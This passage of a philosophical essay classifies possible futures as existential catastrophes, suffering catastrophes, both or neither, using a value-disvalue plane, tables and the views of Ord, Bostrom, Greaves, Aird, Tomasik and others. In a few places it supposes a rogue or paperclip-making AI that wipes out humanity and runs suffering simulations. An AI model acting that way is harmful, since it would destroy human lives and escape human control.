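| Empty universe | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Flourishing future | 100 | 1 | 99 | no | no |
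| Permanent tyranny | 5 | 40 | −35 | yes | yes |
| Mixed future | 75 | 25 | 50 | no | yes |

In the diagram, E is the empty universe, F the flourishing future, T the tyranny and M the mixed future.

```
 D
50 |                                   /
45 |       BOTH                     /      SUFFERING ONLY
40 |  T                          /
35 |                          /
30 |                       /
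25 |                    /                       M
20 |-----------------+------------------------------------------
15 | EXISTENTIAL  /                        NEITHER
10 | ONLY      /
 5 |        /
 0 E-----/-----------------------------------------------------F
   0                            50                            100  P
```

The boundaries cross at (30, 20), so a suffering catastrophe with no more than 30 units of value is always an existential catastrophe as well. The region for existential catastrophes alone is a small closed shape in the corner, while the other three regions extend without limit. The areas do not represent probability, and most of the probability could lie in the corner.

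A third line, D = P, would run through the empty universe parallel to the existential boundary. At k = 1, futures above this line are worse than an empty universe. Some people use "suffering risk" only for suffering that makes the whole future negative, so this line is the boundary for their definition. The tyranny is above it and the mixed future is well below. The narrow strip between the parallel lines contains futures that have lost more than nine-tenths of the reference value but are still better than an empty universe.

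### What a single axis hides

One could identify existential catastrophes from net value alone, because every line of equal net value is parallel to the existential boundary, but one couldn't identify suffering catastrophes that way. The mixed future, a future at (50, 0) with no suffering, and a future at (1,050, 1,000) with fifty times the suffering threshold all have a net value of 50.

No cut-off on the net axis separates suffering catastrophes from other futures, because the empty universe, at 0, is not a suffering catastrophe, but there are suffering catastrophes on either side of it, at −35 and 50. At k = 1, every future with a net value below −20 is a suffering catastrophe, since P can't be negative and disvalue must therefore exceed 20 units. Above −20, one has to know D to tell whether a future is a suffering catastrophe.

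OscarD (2024), in *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, uses a single axis of this kind. Following Ord, the post defines the total value of the future as

V = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>τ</sup> v(t) dt,

where v(t) is the value of the world at time t and τ is the time until extinction. V can be negative, so it is a net figure. Each graph puts V on the horizontal axis and probability density on the vertical one, and there are three graphs, for people with three different priorities:

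- If very bad futures have a significant probability, making them rarer or less bad looks very valuable, however likely extinction is compared with a good future.
- If very bad futures are very unlikely but good ones vary enormously in how good they are, it may be best to turn moderately good futures into astronomically good ones.
- If extinction soon and a moderately good future are both likely, and neither extreme is realistic, preventing extinction looks most important.

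OscarD argues that people with different priorities may disagree about probabilities as well as ethics. The graphs show the disagreement about probabilities clearly, though OscarD suspects that people choose the shapes largely by intuition.

Since V could be astronomically large in either direction, OscarD compresses the axis with the function arcsinh, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but passes smoothly through zero to negative ones. On that scale, using the units above, the tyranny is at −4.2, the empty universe at 0, the mixed future at 4.6 and the flourishing future at 5.3. The mixed future appears close to the flourishing one, although it contains 25 times as much suffering. OscarD uses "S-risks" for the very bad futures at the negative end of the graph, which is natural if the only question is how good the future is overall. A single axis for value also leaves the vertical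 direction free for probability, which the plane can't show without a third dimension.

Lukas Gloor ranks futures along a line in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, and he needs a separate line for each kind of moral view. For people who care most about creating very good futures, the largest gap is between a paradise that spans many galaxies and everything else. For people who care most about preventing bad ones, it is between astronomical suffering and everything else. The position of a "flawed paradise", where perhaps 1 per cent of lives are constant misery, therefore depends on the moral view. On the first line it is close to the perfect paradise. On the second it is roughly level with the world continuing as it is today, or much nearer to astronomical suffering if the view is strongly focused on suffering. On the plane, the flawed paradise stays in one place,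 provided everyone agrees about what is good and what is bad, and different moral views give the existential boundary different slopes.

One reader of *A Simple Two-Axis Model* objected that utility exists for choosing the best outcome, which a two-dimensional model can't do. Another replied that people can make decisions without ranking every outcome. The objection is correct about choosing between whole futures if one maximises expected value, and k makes this possible by combining value and disvalue into a single number. But deciding whether a future counts as a suffering catastrophe requires information that is lost when the two are combined.

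### Outcomes and events

Each point on the plane represents a complete future. An event such as a war, a treaty or a coup usually leaves many futures possible, so it moves probability from some points to others instead of having a point of its own.

Suppose that preventing some disaster would cut the chance of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent, and that the chances of the other three futures would rise in proportion to how likely they already were.

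| Future | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing future | 50% | 56.25% |
| Mixed future | 20% | 22.5% |
| Empty universe | 20% | 10% |
| Permanent tyranny | 10% | 11.25% |

The chance of an existential catastrophe falls from 30 to 21.25 per cent, while the chance of a suffering catastrophe rises from 30 to 33.75 per cent. The expected net value rises from 56 to 63. Pettigrew (2022) argues more generally, in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, that any effort to secure a long happy future also raises the chance of a long miserable one, since it might make the future long without making it happy.

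The result depends on where the freed probability goes. In the comments on OscarD's post, Vasco Grilo argued that it would mostly go to worlds only slightly better than those in which humanity soon dies out. OscarD thought that spreading it evenly over all the other futures was more natural unless there was a specific reason not to. If Grilo is right and the 10 percentage points go to a future at (1, 0), the chance of an existential catastrophe stays at 30 per cent, because humanity avoids immediate extinction but still loses nearly all its potential value.

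Plotting an event at the average of its possible outcomes can be misleading. For example, a coup might be equally likely to lead to the flourishing future or to the tyranny. The average of these outcomes is (52.5, 20.5), which is in the region for suffering catastrophes alone, although neither outcome is in that region. The probability of a suffering catastrophe is the sum of the probabilities of all the outcomes above the line.

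We can apply Greaves's definition using only the average, because the expected net value is the expected P minus k times the expected D. Her definition and the sloping line can therefore classify the same history differently. Her dictatorship with an escape hatch is a catastrophe by her definition, but if people escape and then flourish, their future is far from the existential region.

### What the plane takes for granted

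Placing a future on the plane requires three disputed assumptions: that its value and disvalue can be measured, that each can be added up, and that the two can be kept separate.

Measurement requires numbers that represent how much better one future is than another, as well as which is better. Forethought notes that not every moral view provides such numbers. On some views, certain pairs of outcomes can't be compared, so there may be no fact about which side of the sloping line a future is on.

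Plotting value and disvalue separately requires deciding whether to first subtract suffering from happiness within each life. Suppose every life in the mixed future contains three times as much happiness as suffering. If we add up experiences, the future is at (75, 25). If we add up the net value of each life, it is at (50, 0), and the suffering catastrophe no longer appears on the plane. In Daniel's version, where the suffering is in a separate quarter of the universe, the catastrophe appears under either method if those who suffer have bad lives overall. Adding up experiences seems safer for assessing suffering risks, because a person's good years then don't cancel out their agony.

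Subtraction is only one way to combine the totals. *Utilitarianism Without Trade-Offs* considers judging actions by the ratio of benefit to harm, and compares an action with 5 units of benefit and 1 of harm to one with 100 and 10. But the ratio ignores scale, so it would rank the flourishing future, at (100, 1), equal to a future at (1, 0.01), which has a hundredth as much value and disvalue.

Forethought also discusses views on which value has an upper limit, so that extra good things matter less and less as the total grows. On such views, a future's value depends heavily on whether one subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit (joint aggregation) or applies a limit to each and then subtracts (separate aggregation). Suppose that x units of good or bad count for x/(x + 10), which approaches 1 as x grows. The reference future is then worth 100/110, or about 0.91.

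| How to combine the totals | Mixed future's worth | As a share of the reference future |
|---|---|---|
| No limit: 75 − 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Joint: 50/60 | 0.83 | 92% |
| Separate: 75/85 − 25/35 | 0.17 | 18% |

The mixed future is nearly as good as the reference future by one method and not far from an existential catastrophe by another. Separate aggregation also bends the existential boundary into a curve that levels off at D = 100, above which no amount of value can keep a future out of the existential region. Forethought considers separate aggregation the more natural method, but points out how demanding it is. If a good society around a single star is already halfway to the upper limit, and good and bad are symmetrical, misery around one star in 10<sup>22</sup> is enough to remove more than half of the future's achievable value.

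Other critics accept both axes but deny that any finite k converts one into the other. Karl Popper, whom Vinding quotes, objected to a continuous scale that treats pain as negative pleasure, and held that pleasure can't outweigh pain, especially another person's pain. Vinding accordingly draws reducing suffering and increasing happiness as arrows at right angles, and attaches urgency only to reducing suffering. The philosopher Clark Wolf, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering, regards happiness as good but incommensurate with suffering. These critics can keep the horizontal line, but the sloping one is meaningless on their views.

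Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, gives an argument for a similar conclusion. Its main premises are roughly that a large enough population in terrible agony is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living, and that adding any number of happy lives makes the world worse if enough lives not worth living are added with them. So for any happy population, there is some number of mildly bad lives that would make the combined addition worse than adding nothing. Replacing those mildly bad lives with the population in agony makes it worse still. The same population in agony outweighs every happy population, so no amount of happiness can compensate for it. Someone who wants to keep a finite k has to reject one of the premises or the structural principles that connect them. A totalist would reject the first premise, because enough mildly bad lives add up to any amount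 of disvalue.

The most radical critics remove the horizontal axis. Vinding describes Epicurean and Buddhist views on which an experience free of pain, fear and boredom is already as good as it can be, and pleasure adds nothing. Lukas Gloor's "tranquilism" holds that a state of mind is bad if and only if it contains a craving for change. People with such views may still value other things, such as achievement or virtue, which P would then measure. If they don't, every future lies on the vertical axis, none is better than the empty universe, and there is no reference future at (100, 0) for humanity to lose.

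## Which futures are both, one or neither

This section uses Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, with the threshold set at losing nine-tenths of the future's possible value. For suffering catastrophes, it uses Daniel's older definition, which makes a comparison with all the suffering on Earth so far. It also assumes that happy lives are worth having, so extinction would destroy something of value. Some classifications change under other definitions, and most depend on facts that a short description of the case leaves open.

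### Lost value without vast suffering

An extinction that permanently ends sentient life is an existential catastrophe on every definition. It isn't a suffering catastrophe, although the dying may suffer terribly. The essay *Not all extinctions are equal* compares ways of going extinct by several features, including suffering, and rates the suffering as high if a misaligned AI is responsible. But the deaths of the eight billion people alive today, however painful, would add less than a tenth to the roughly 100 billion that have already occurred.

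The verdict is less certain if only humans die. *Conflicting effects of existential risk mitigation* distinguishes between the extinction of humans, of all animals, and of all life. Without humans, wild animals would presumably go on suffering for a long time, and one of their lineages might evolve human-level intelligence and become able to cause suffering on a cosmic scale. If all animals died, an intelligent species would have to evolve from plants, which is much less likely.

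Bostrom describes a future in which civilisation is rich and technologically advanced but everything of value is lost, because no being has any welfare that matters morally. He calls it "an uninhabited society". The EA Forum's wiki entry on dystopias explains how it might come about. People might hand over more and more work to AI agents or digital copies of human minds, and computers might turn out to be incapable of consciousness. Or the machines might be capable of consciousness but lose it through competition, because representing an agent's goals explicitly may take less computation than steering it by pleasure and pain. They might still claim that they were conscious and that their lives were worth living.

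Nothing in this society can suffer, so it is an existential catastrophe only. If welfare is all that has value, the society is at the same point on the plane as the empty universe. Someone who thinks that knowledge or beauty is good even when nobody experiences it would place the society further to the right. If they gave it more than 10 units of value, it would no longer be an existential catastrophe.

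A mistake about whether the machines are conscious would matter more. If they can feel after all, the same civilisation could be a flourishing future or, if their work is painful enough, both an existential catastrophe and a suffering catastrophe. Observers could know everything about its economy and technology and still not know which it was.

The third case is a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord describes a catastrophe that ruins the environment and leaves people as foragers forever. If 10 million foragers were alive at any one time and lived for 50 years on average, there would be 200 billion of them over a million years, which is about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. That is roughly twice the number of people who have lived so far. This is not a vast increase, so the collapse is only an existential catastrophe.

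Over a billion years, however, there would be 200 trillion foragers, or 2,000 times as many people as have ever lived. If their lives were hard, their suffering would vastly exceed all human suffering so far, and the collapse would be both an existential catastrophe and a suffering catastrophe. It would still be existential because 200 trillion lives are only 2 per cent of the number Bostrom estimates the Earth alone could support.

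In a comment on Aird's article about these categories, Arepo distinguishes an unrecoverable collapse from one that people in practice never recover from. An unrecoverable collapse could result if so much land became permanently uninhabitable that no global economy could develop again. Arepo thinks this is much less likely than people simply failing to recover.

The distinction matters on Greaves's definition. If people had an even chance of recovery after the collapse, the collapse destroyed only about half of the expected value, which is not enough to make it an existential catastrophe if α is 0.9. If they then never recovered, the finished future would still be in the existential region of the plane. "Recovery" is also ambiguous. Arepo finds that writers use it for anything from rebuilding industry to regaining a space programme that could settle other worlds, so a society that rebuilt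 its factories but never left the Earth would have recovered in only one sense.

### Lost value and vast suffering

A permanent tyranny over miserable subjects is the standard example of a future that falls under both existential risk and suffering risk. Ord classes it as an unrecoverable dystopia. Aird imagines a stable global regime that keeps many billions of people in every generation in conditions like slavery.

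Whether a permanent tyranny is also a suffering risk depends on how long "permanent" is. A regime with 10 billion subjects who live for 80 years on average would rule 125 billion people in a thousand years, about as many as have ever lived. Unless their lives were far worse than most past lives, total human suffering would only roughly double. In a million years the regime would rule 125 trillion people, and the suffering would easily pass the threshold. So a tyranny that ended in extinction after a few thousand years might be an existential catastrophe without passing the suffering threshold, even though the people living under it would notice no difference from one that lasted a million years.

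The outcome also depends on the rulers' aims. If they kept their subjects docile and content, the regime would again be an existential catastrophe but not a suffering one. But DiGiovanni warns that people who want others to suffer may be unusually good at gaining power, because sadism tends to occur together with narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation.

A society can be miserable without a tyrant, though. The EA Forum entry recounts a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander about a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anybody who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop. If it lasted long enough, it would be both kinds of catastrophe, even though nobody had wanted it.

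Human extinction can also lead to vast suffering if whatever replaces humanity creates minds of its own. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) considers the stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. He argues that an AI intelligent enough to replace humanity would also do science, including experiments on sentient creatures, and would need many robots, possibly sentient ones, to run its mines and factories.

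Such a machine might also simulate evolution on many planets to learn what kinds of aliens it could meet. DiGiovanni points out that a sufficiently detailed simulation might contain generations of animals that really suffer. Whoever ran it might leave the suffering in to keep the results accurate or to save effort.

This outcome is both an existential catastrophe and a suffering catastrophe, but Bostrom's and Ord's definitions classify the existential part differently. If the machine counts as intelligent life that began on Earth, then under Bostrom's definition the outcome destroys the potential for *desirable* development but is not extinction. Ord includes new kinds of moral agent in "humanity", but a paperclip maker that cannot respond to moral reasons is not a moral agent, so under his definition humanity is extinct.

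If the simulated animals feel nothing, the outcome is an existential catastrophe but not a suffering catastrophe. If the machine instead fills the universe with happy minds, the outcome may be neither, as Greaves allows.

The remaining case in this group is one of Ord's "desired dystopias", futures that most of their inhabitants want. In this case, society never recognises some major form of harm and so continues it forever. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* suggests that the victims might be digital minds, or wild animals that people have spread to other planets.

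In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) distinguish four futures by whether advanced AI systems are conscious and whether society believes they are. They judge the worst to be the one where the systems are conscious but society believes they aren't, because people might then cause more suffering than ever before, possibly more than they cause to animals in farming, industry and research. The opposite error, treating unfeeling machines as conscious, could help bring about Bostrom's uninhabited society.

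One of Aird's readers asked why a decision to lock in vast nonhuman suffering should count as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives. Aird replied that destroying humanity's potential essentially means ruling out anything close to the best possible future, and that a future with astronomical suffering is probably not close to the best.

That standard is stricter than Ord's, which requires the loss of the greater part of humanity's potential. Suppose that people enjoy 100 units of value and never notice 25 units of suffering among digital minds. At an exchange rate of 1, the net value is 75, which is well short of the best but far above the existential threshold of 10. For the future to be an existential catastrophe, the suffering would have to exceed 90 units, or the exchange rate would have to exceed 3.6. Unnoticed suffering therefore puts a future in both categories only if it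 cancels nearly all the good.

### Recovery and flourishing

A war or pandemic from which humanity fully recovers is neither kind of catastrophe, even if it kills hundreds of millions of people. But full recovery has to include more than population and wealth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, worry that a society rebuilt after a disaster might have worse values, or might develop dangerous technology in an arms race. They see the present as an unusually promising period of social progress. Nobody really understands what caused this progress, so nobody can be confident that it would resume after an interruption.

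They roughly estimate that preventing such disasters has about half the long-term importance of preventing extinction, mainly because the disasters are much more likely. If they are ten times as likely, each would do, on average, a twentieth as much long-term damage as extinction. That is serious, but far below any reasonable threshold for an existential catastrophe. Even with that average, a few disasters could do permanent and nearly total damage, and these would be existential catastrophes despite the apparent recovery.

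A flourishing future with little suffering is the other example of a future that is neither, though both judgments depend on where one sets the standard. The EA Forum entry describes a world where everyone permanently has the quality of life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries. Most people would be delighted with it, but on classical utilitarianism, worlds designed to produce the best possible experiences could be so much better that this one would count as a dystopia.

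How much suffering counts as "little" is just as open to dispute, as the headache utopia showed. Arepo suggests an even milder example, a universe of happy people who occasionally feel a moment of melancholy for their ancestors. On a sufficiently negative view of ethics, this would be a suffering catastrophe. Arepo would rather discuss specific scenarios, such as the systematic oppression of animals, and wants anyone who uses the general term to state the ethical view behind it.

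### Suffering that nobody is left to relieve

Suppose animals on many distant planets suffer from hunger and disease, and humanity, which might eventually have helped them, dies out first. Tomasik credits the philosopher David Pearce with the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for sending probes to help such animals. Aird suggests in a footnote that human extinction or permanent collapse could itself be a suffering catastrophe if vast numbers of beings are suffering elsewhere and humanity has the potential to help them.

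Aird defines a suffering catastrophe as an event or process *involving* suffering on an astronomical scale, whereas the Center on Long-Term Risk's definition refers to events that *bring about* suffering. If the animals would undergo 1,000 units of suffering after human extinction but only 400 if humanity survived to help them, extinction brings about 600 units in the sense that they would not otherwise have occurred. In ordinary language, extinction brings about none of the suffering, just as when a doctor dies on the way to a patient, the patient may suffer more as a result, but the illness causes the pain.

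If unprevented suffering counts, a peaceful decision never to leave the solar system would also be a suffering catastrophe, because it would make the same difference of 600 units. Many people would resist that conclusion. Refusing to count unprevented suffering is also awkward, because Baumann's natural suffering risks already include the possibility that people fail to reduce such suffering when they could. The animals' fate would then be a suffering catastrophe if humans survived and ignored them, but not if humans died out, which would be strange. Survivors who do nothing are to blame in a way that the dead are not, but blame is not part of any of the definitions.

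If unprevented suffering counts, so must the suffering that extinction prevents. Had humans gone on to relieve 600 units and create 900, their extinction would leave the universe with 300 units less. Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70 per cent that settling space would cause more suffering than it relieved. He doubts that rescue missions would do much good:

- Nobody has found any alien life, and most of it may resemble bacteria or plants.
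- Environmentalists might want to leave alien habitats alone.
- Others might not want to spend the energy unless they also planned to mine the planets.

DiGiovanni adds that people might not care about the animals, or might fear accidentally making things worse, though better forecasting could reduce that fear.

Tomasik would expect total suffering to rise even if every reachable planet had suffering animals and humanity was committed to helping them. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that captured more could run vastly more minds on computers. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If computers used all of the Sun's light and contained only a millionth as much suffering per unit of light as the Earth does, they would contain about 2,000 times the Earth's total. Nobody knows whether a millionth is close to the true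 figure, which would be zero if future people learned to design minds that did not suffer.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful. They think future agents' preferences are more likely to agree with what we would want on reflection than to oppose it, so these agents would tend to improve whatever they found. If the universe is already full of disvalue that they could reduce, humanity's survival might do more good than harm, even on a view that gives disvalue great weight. Brauner and Grosse-Holz stress that this is highly speculative, and they expect most of the benefit to come from discoveries that nobody can yet imagine. Tomasik expects unforeseen discoveries to increase suffering as well as reduce it. He thinks that if people found an enormous new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

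Extinction could also allow suffering that does not exist yet, if aliens settled the region that humanity would have occupied. Tomasik supposes that settlement by aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering and settlement guided by human values only 0.5. He also allows an even chance that human values would lose control, to a rogue AI for instance, in which case settlement from Earth would be as bad as settlement by aliens. The expected suffering from Earth's settlement is then

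0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Human extinction would increase expected suffering only if the chance of aliens arriving instead were above 75 per cent. Tomasik finds it hard to justify a figure that high, though he is uncertain because the result depends on many assumptions.

The lost chance of rescue matters to the definition of existential catastrophe, whether or not one also calls the outcome a "suffering catastrophe". Convergence Analysis reads Ord as including the power to protect other beings in humanity's potential, so the relief humans would have brought to the 600 units of suffering is part of what extinction destroys. Even someone who cares only about suffering could therefore regard extinction as an existential catastrophe, if they expected humans to relieve more suffering than they caused.

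### Animal suffering that simply continues

In the other hard case, people go on farming animals as they do today, and wild animals live and die as they always have, for as long as the Earth remains habitable. *Conflicting effects of existential risk mitigation* describes the present suffering of farmed and wild animals as extreme but not astronomical. Its severity is hardly in doubt. Daniel uses hens in battery cages to illustrate severity, and says people commonly think such a life is so bad that it is better not to bring the animal into existence. It remains unclear whether this suffering could add up to an astronomical total over enough time.

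On the older definition, a billion more years of this would be a suffering catastrophe if only people and farm animals counted, but probably not if wild animals did too. The more animals someone counts, the less likely this future is to qualify, because the total of past suffering grows along with the total of future suffering.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that for every living person there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish, but 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least a hundred million insects and spiders. With so many animals, the result depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human gets a millionth of the weight if weight is proportional to the number of neurons, but a thousandth if it is proportional to the square root of that number. In their model of a future where humans and animals spread through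 space together, the total is positive when animals are weighted by number of neurons and negative when they are weighted by its square root.

DiGiovanni writes that the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. This is hard to believe if wild animals' suffering has much weight, because they have been suffering for hundreds of millions of years. If it has little weight, DiGiovanni may be right, but then a billion more years of farming would also be a suffering catastrophe on the older definition.

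The newer definition compares the continuing suffering with the total suffering expected in the future. DiGiovanni argues that even if today's causes of suffering never went away, the total would be low compared with what a civilisation spread across space could create. As long as there is a reasonable chance of suffering on that larger scale, the continuing suffering on Earth is not significant. If everyone knew that people would never leave Earth, the same suffering would make up nearly all of the expected total.

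It is also unclear what the event would be. If people already expect animal suffering to continue forever, its continuation does not raise expected suffering. But they may expect it to decline. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that farming will probably shrink as people's moral concern widens and meat substitutes become cheaper, although meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years. In that case, an event that made present farming permanent would raise expected suffering, and that event, rather than the farming itself, would be the candidate for a suffering catastrophe.

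Whether a future that keeps its animal farms is an existential catastrophe depends on what happens to the rest of civilisation. If everything stays as it is, the future is an existential catastrophe even without counting the animals' suffering, because Ord counts giving up progress for good as one. If humanity flourishes across the galaxy and keeps its farms only on Earth, it is not, because the farms' disvalue is tiny compared with the value elsewhere. If the farms spread along with the people, the future becomes a desired dystopia, which people want because they fail to see the harm to the animals.

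Animal suffering affects how bad the locked-in world would be. Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, treats the value of the planet's continued existence as an open question because there is so much suffering on it. If the present world is worse than nothing, keeping it as it is would be worse than an empty universe. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* allows that the end of all life on Earth could be positive in the view of someone who believes this and expects the world to stay the same. Extinction and lock-in would both still be existential catastrophes, so the label would not help anyone choose between them.

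### Aird's diagrams and the third circle

Aird drew three Venn diagrams to correct the mistakes of treating suffering risks as entirely separate from existential risks or as a subset of them. The first divides existential catastrophes into extinction and "failed continuation", in which humanity survives but loses its potential. The second adds global catastrophes, and the third shows existential, global and suffering catastrophes as overlapping circles. The sizes of the areas do not indicate how likely each outcome is.

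A future can fall inside or outside each of the three categories, which gives eight possible combinations. Global catastrophes only partly overlap with the other two categories because Bostrom and Ćirković count only deaths and economic damage, and even a totalitarian regime might take power with little of either. Unlike the other two labels, "global catastrophe" depends on things people can observe at the time. They could therefore correctly conclude that no global catastrophe had occurred while missing a much worse existential or suffering catastrophe.

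Arepo objected in the comments that the names are misleading, since an existential catastrophe need not threaten anyone's existence or seem catastrophic, and a global catastrophe need not affect the whole globe. Arepo wondered whether to reject all the terms and start again, and wanted a word for anything that falls into at least one of two categories, especially the existential and the global. In a later essay, Arepo added that Covid had probably killed over 20 million people and cost more than 10 trillion dollars. That puts it above Bostrom and Ćirković's thresholds, yet it was unclear whether people concerned with the long-term future treated it as a global catastrophe. A fixed sum of money also means less as the world grows richer. The world economy had grown to about two and a half times its size in 20 years, so the same loss would have been about two and a half times as large a share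 of it 20 years earlier.

Arepo also objects that overlapping circles imply no formal relationship between the concepts. That is true, but it is hardly a fault if the concepts are independent. They are less independent on some moral views. Aird warns that the third diagram might be wrong on a strongly suffering-focused theory, under which anything short of almost eradicating suffering might count as an existential catastrophe. The circle for suffering catastrophes would then lie entirely inside the circle for existential catastrophes.

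The table gives the verdicts on Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, Daniel's older threshold for suffering, and Bostrom and Ćirković's definition of global catastrophe.

| Future | Existential? | Suffering? | Global? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction that leaves no sentient life | yes | no | yes | animals survive, or intelligent life evolves again |
| Wealthy civilisation of unconscious machines | yes | no | not necessarily | the machines can feel, or knowledge and beauty have value unexperienced |
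| Collapse to a small population, with no recovery | yes | no | yes | hard lives continue for a billion years |
| Permanent tyranny over miserable subjects | yes | yes | not necessarily | the regime lasts only a thousand years, or its subjects are content |
| Extinction by an AI that runs vast numbers of suffering simulations | yes | yes | yes | the simulated beings feel nothing, or are happy |
| Desired dystopia blind to suffering animals or digital minds | yes, if the suffering cancels nearly all the good | yes | not necessarily | the suffering is small compared with the good, or k is different |
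| War or pandemic followed by recovery | no | no | yes | the survivors' values or institutions are permanently much worse |
| Flourishing future with little suffering | no | no | no | a far better future was possible, or the population is so large that rare suffering adds up |
| Extinction that leaves distant suffering unrelieved | yes | disputed | yes | whether unprevented suffering counts, and whether humans would have relieved more than they caused |
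| Present animal suffering continues for a billion years | yes, if civilisation as a whole stays as it is | depends on which animals count | no | humanity flourishes elsewhere, or wild animals count for little |

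## Are suffering risks a kind of existential risk?

Aird's diagrams leave room for suffering catastrophes that are not existential catastrophes. Other writers treat suffering risks as one kind of existential risk, which leaves no such room. Their argument has two premises:

1. A suffering catastrophe has the widest possible scope and the worst possible severity.
2. Any outcome with that scope and severity permanently destroys most of humanity's potential.

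On the standard definitions, an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential is an existential catastrophe. So if every suffering risk is a risk of such an event, every suffering risk is also an existential risk.

Daniel made the best-known version of this argument in his 2017 talk, calling suffering risks "the worst existential risks" in the title. He makes the first premise true by definition, since he defines suffering risks as those with the largest scope and severity on Bostrom's grid, and any risk with that scope and severity meets Bostrom's criteria for an existential risk. Daniel thinks a suffering catastrophe would be worse than extinction in both scope and severity, because it would threaten all sentient life in the universe and would create disvalue as well as remove value.

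Others reach the same conclusion with less argument. The wiki entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, applies Bostrom's 2002 definition and concludes that s-risks qualify because they threaten to curtail humanity's potential. An earlier version claimed this only of "many" s-risks. The entry calls the classification a useful reminder that some existential risks are frightening because of the bad experiences they would cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of AI dangers, calls suffering risks "a special class of existential risks" in an optional note, without arguing for it.

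Althaus and Gloor had published a counterexample a year before Daniel's talk, for the organisation where he worked. They describe a future with 10<sup>35</sup> happy beings and 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones, which is a suffering risk but not an existential risk. Even the published text of Daniel's talk includes the qualification, in a passage updated in June 2019, that some suffering risks may not be existential risks, depending on what one means by humanity's "potential".

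The same disagreement came up on the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant said, as a clarification, that s-risks are existential risks, but withdrew the remark after the critic who had used the headache example replied. That critic agrees that truly hellish futures are existential risks, and especially bad ones. The dispute is over cases where vast suffering leaves a lot of good in place, or where the suffering ends.

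### A universe three-quarters happy

Daniel's qualification relies on the mixed future, in which suffering fills a quarter of the universe and happiness fills the rest. If the suffering is severe, this is a suffering catastrophe by his definition, but it is much less clear that humanity has lost most of its potential. With the numbers used for the plane and an exchange rate of 1, the mixed future has a net value of 50 out of a possible 100. Losing half is a terrible waste, but Bostrom's "flawed realisation" achieves only a small part of the possible value.

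Daniel writes that someone who regards this universe as humanity's full potential seems to need to believe that its happiness outweighs its suffering. This is true, but one can reject the second premise without regarding the universe that way. To be a counterexample, the mixed future only has to preserve enough of humanity's potential, not fulfil it.

The argument fails here because "scope" means different things in the two premises. A suffering catastrophe requires a vast *number* of victims, whereas suffering destroys most of humanity's potential only if it affects or outweighs a large *share* of what is good in the future. On today's Earth, a vast number of victims would also be a large share of the population, since a disaster with seven billion victims would affect most of humanity. In a population spread across the universe, a vast number can be a tiny share. Althaus and Gloor's 10<sup>25</sup>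 victims are only one in ten billion of the inhabitants. Daniel's definition supports the claim that the suffering is "on a cosmic scale", but not his further claim that it threatens all sentient life.

The second premise could still hold under a stricter standard for existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie describe existential risks as threats from which humanity could never recover its "full potential", which they say includes moral heights as well as technological and cultural ones. A civilisation that can never relieve the suffering in a quarter of its universe has surely not achieved its full potential.

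Taken literally, though, this standard would count almost any permanent loss as an existential catastrophe. Althaus and Gloor concede in a footnote that their 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings reduce humanity's potential in a "rather weak sense", because they could have been happy instead. If each happy being adds one unit of value and each unhappy being subtracts one, the loss is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> units out of a future worth about 10<sup>35</sup>, or one part in five billion. Permanently losing one star system out of five billion would then also be an existential catastrophe.

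Aird's reply to a reader suggests a less extreme standard, on which an existential catastrophe rules out anything close to the best possible future. By this standard, losing one star system in five billion is not an existential catastrophe, but the mixed future is one if nobody can ever help its victims, because half the possible value is not close to the best. Yet *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* uses the same mixed future as an example of a suffering catastrophe that might *not* be existential. The example works only under the post's more demanding condition for an existential catastrophe, that humanity loses "the vast majority" of its potential.

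Greaves's definition makes the answer depend on what people could expect beforehand. Suppose the expected value of humanity's future is 60 and extinction would reduce it to 0. If an event makes the mixed future certain, the expected value falls from 60 to 50, a loss of only a sixth. If humanity's prospects had been worse, with an expected value of 40, the same event would have raised it by 10. It would have brought about a suffering catastrophe and improved humanity's prospects at the same time. (These results assume an exchange rate of 1. At any rate above 2.6, the mixed future loses more than nine-tenths of the reference value.)

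Whether this outcome is an existential catastrophe also depends on whether the people in the happy part of the universe could still help. If they could rescue the victims at any time but never do, a much better future remains open, and humanity is wasting its potential rather than losing it. The suffering would be just as great, and neither Daniel's definition of suffering risk nor the newer one requires that it be impossible to stop, or even that it last.

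### Suffering that comes to an end

Greaves describes a case called "Short-lived astronomical suffering", which tests whether a suffering catastrophe has to be permanent. In the twenty-first century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people whose lives consist of nothing but torture. They outnumber all the people expected to live after 2200. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal.

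Suppose, for example, that the expected value of humanity's future is 60 units in the 2020s, with 1 unit before 2200 and 59 after it. Suppose also that the torture adds 100 units of disvalue and that the exchange rate is 1. The table compares the torture with a dictatorship that permanently reduces the expected value of every period by 99 per cent.

| Period counted | Neither event | Short-lived torture | Permanent dictatorship |
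|---|---|---|---|
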